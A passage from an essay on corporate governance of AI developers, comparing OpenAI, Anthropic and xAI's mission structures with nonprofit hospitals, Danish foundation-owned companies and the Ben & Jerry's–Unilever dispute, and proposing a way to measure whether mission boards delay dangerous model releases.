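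By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which bought it in February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to The Next Web (2026). Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes at 85.1%. SpaceX's *S-1/A* confirms that he can elect the whole board and that his removal depends on votes he controls. Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard, called the removal rule "not common" because the decision usually belongs to the board, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. SpaceX's directors can advise and question Musk, but they cannot dismiss him, as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, even over a dangerous model.

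OpenAI spent most of a year negotiating its restructuring with two attorneys general and had to leave the nonprofit in control. xAI only had to amend its charter, and the change became widely known more than a year later. A mission structure can therefore make abandoning a commitment slower and more public, even if it has little effect on ordinary decisions. Benefit status offers much less protection when no outside party oversees it.

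### Nonprofit hospitals and the same financial incentive

American hospitals allow a much larger comparison, because nonprofit, for-profit and public hospitals treat similar patients under the same payment rules. The economist Mark Duggan studied them in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000). In the early 1990s, California began making large extra payments to hospitals where poor patients made up more than about a quarter of the work. The payments made many patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people, profitable to treat, while uninsured patients remained unprofitable.

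Duggan found that nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as for-profit ones did. Both attracted profitable Medicaid patients away from public hospitals, left the uninsured there, and used the extra revenue largely to build up financial assets instead of improving care for the poor. Public hospitals responded much less, because the local governments that owned them cut their own contributions when the state's money arrived. Duggan found no sign that the programme had improved poor patients' health.

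This evidence counts more strongly against the mission explanation than anything from the AI industry. The nonprofit hospitals had no shareholders demanding returns, yet they behaved like companies that did. Their choice of patients is harder to defend than their saving money, since a hospital may later spend what it saves on patients.

Other research on hospitals is more favourable to nonprofits. In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner studied upcoding, in which hospitals record a more serious diagnosis to earn more. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of patients with pneumonia and similar infections whom hospitals placed in the best-paid category rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit ones, and 37 points at those that had converted to for-profit status.

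Both results may hold if nonprofit status restrains conduct that is close to fraud more than conduct that is merely uncharitable. If so, an AI board would be more likely to refuse to hide a test result than to refuse a profitable release whose danger is uncertain. The figure for converted hospitals seems worrying for OpenAI, but hospitals often convert when they are short of money, and the shortage alone could make them more aggressive.

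Duggan's later paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), may be the most relevant to AI. He found that nonprofit hospitals responded more strongly to the payments if they had many for-profit competitors nearby, and that differences in their finances did not explain this. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, Meta and xAI, so on this evidence their missions should affect their conduct less than if they competed only with similar organisations.

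Hospitals and AI developers both sell something whose quality customers cannot easily check, and their executives need revenue to keep them operating. But a new hospital wing might cost a few hundred million dollars, and a rival that opens one six months earlier does not win the national market. AI developers commit hundreds of billions and fear that falling months behind could be fatal. The nonprofit hospitals also had no equivalent of OpenAI's safety committee, which has a specific power to stop a product and a rule against considering stockholders' returns. Duggan's results are a strong reason for caution about relying on nonprofit status, but they provide no evidence about that kind of rule.

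### Companies owned by foundations

Charitable foundations control many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues, in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often and borrowed less than other companies. About 60% of the foundation-owned companies survived for forty years, compared with about 10% of the others.

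The real effect of foundation ownership is probably smaller than that. Founders tend to give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so weak companies fail before they can become foundation-owned. The evidence on profits is less dramatic and perhaps more believable. Thomsen and Caspar Rose, in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed at least as well as other listed companies.

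A charity can therefore control a large business for decades without ruining it. This offers OpenAI's investors some comfort, because its legal arrangement is similar. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but about 77% of the votes, while the OpenAI Foundation holds roughly a quarter of OpenAI's shares but appoints every director. But survival and profit don't measure restraint, and a foundation that lives on dividends has more reason to want a healthy company than to give up profit for the public.

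A guardian with real control over a company may use it to make the company move faster. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other independent directors said they would leave after failing to agree on the board's future with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the company. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company. The foundation used its power because it thought the company was responding too slowly to competition in weight-loss drugs.

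How a foundation organises its control also seems to matter. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 and found that companies were more profitable when the foundation kept its own board and managers more separate from the company's. This is only a correlation, and it concerns profit, but it counts against OpenAI's argument that its two boards need to overlap to work well, since many Danish companies do well with more separation.

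The Danish model depends on patience in raising capital, and this is the feature that carries over least to AI. Foundation-owned companies borrow little and grow mostly from their own profits, so their foundations seldom have to bargain with new investors. Novo Nordisk spent roughly $9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025 and could cover it with cash from its business. Anthropic's contractual commitments for the year after September 2026 are nearly eight times that amount. A foundation that kept an AI company to the Danish pace of growth would probably retain control, but the company would lose the AI race.

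### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

In the dispute between Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, the independent board responsible for the mission and the corporate owner each thought a decision was theirs. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker for about $326 million, their agreement gave the board primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and left financial and operational matters to Unilever. The licence to sell ice cream in Israel fell under both sets of responsibilities, so each side could claim the right to decide.

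When Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee in 2022, the independent board sued, but a federal judge in New York refused to block the deal because he thought the harm it alleged was too speculative. The two sides settled that December. The directors believed their contract supported them, but Unilever owned the business and could act before a court decided what the contract meant.

Despite the settlement, the board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had stopped it from speaking about the war in Gaza. Fortune also reports an accusation that Unilever dismissed the chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the company's activism. Unilever said it had tried to follow the agreed process and regretted that a confidential conversation about an employee's career had become public. In late 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company.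 The new owner soon set a nine-year limit on directors' service, which ended the term of the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

Boycotts and lawsuits followed the board's 2021 announcement about Israel, but they probably did not cause the whole fall in Unilever's market value that Fried and Reiter cite. In the week of the announcement, Unilever also told investors that rising costs would hurt its margins. The case is stronger evidence that guardians can cause expensive conflict than it is for any particular estimate of the cost.

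The independent board could speak publicly, sue and object, but it could not dismiss the chief executive on its own or stop Unilever from selling part of the business. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are stronger in this respect because they choose directors of the company that owns the product. However, Unilever could not simply vote out the independent directors, whereas a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can override the Trust.

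The sale of Ben & Jerry's Israeli business is relevant to AI because control of a product can pass to someone the guardian does not control. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 under the agreement that accompanied the 2025 restructuring. If OpenAI's safety committee halted a release, the effect would depend heavily on whether Microsoft could still sell the model. The comparison is weaker on capital, because Unilever had already paid for Ben & Jerry's, whereas AI companies' guardians may have to restrain investors whose money they will need again next year.

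### The comparison that would settle it

Duggan could separate legal form from other influences because the same incentive reached many hospitals at once, and he could see how each had behaved beforehand. The AI industry has too few companies to copy this exactly. Suppose outside auditors found the same serious flaw in models from six companies, two of which had mission structures, and a repair would cost each company a tenth of its annual revenue. If only those two held their models back, the result could still be luck, since two companies picked at random would be the same pair one time in 15. The founders, rather than the legal structures, could also be the cause, and a second flaw would not rule this out because the same founders would still be in charge.

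A better comparison would follow one company, possibly Anthropic, as the body that protects its mission gained power while its founders stayed. The Trust's directors held a majority too briefly in spring 2026 for researchers to learn much from it, but they could hold one for years once the vacant seat is filled long-term. Researchers could then compare how the company handled similar dangers before and after that lasting majority began. Google DeepMind could serve as the control, since changes in the market or the law would affect it too.

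Suppose Anthropic delayed one in ten models with serious warnings before the Trust gained its majority and four in ten afterwards. If Google DeepMind went from one in ten to two in ten over the same period, the Trust's majority would account for roughly two of Anthropic's three extra delays per ten such models. If both companies changed by the same amount, the majority would have had no visible effect.

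The count would have to include only cases where directors saw the warning before the release and expected a delay to be expensive. Anthropic and Google would need to record, in the same format, what their safety staff reported, when directors received it, how long any delay lasted and how much revenue they expected to lose. An auditor could check those records without publishing the details of any model.
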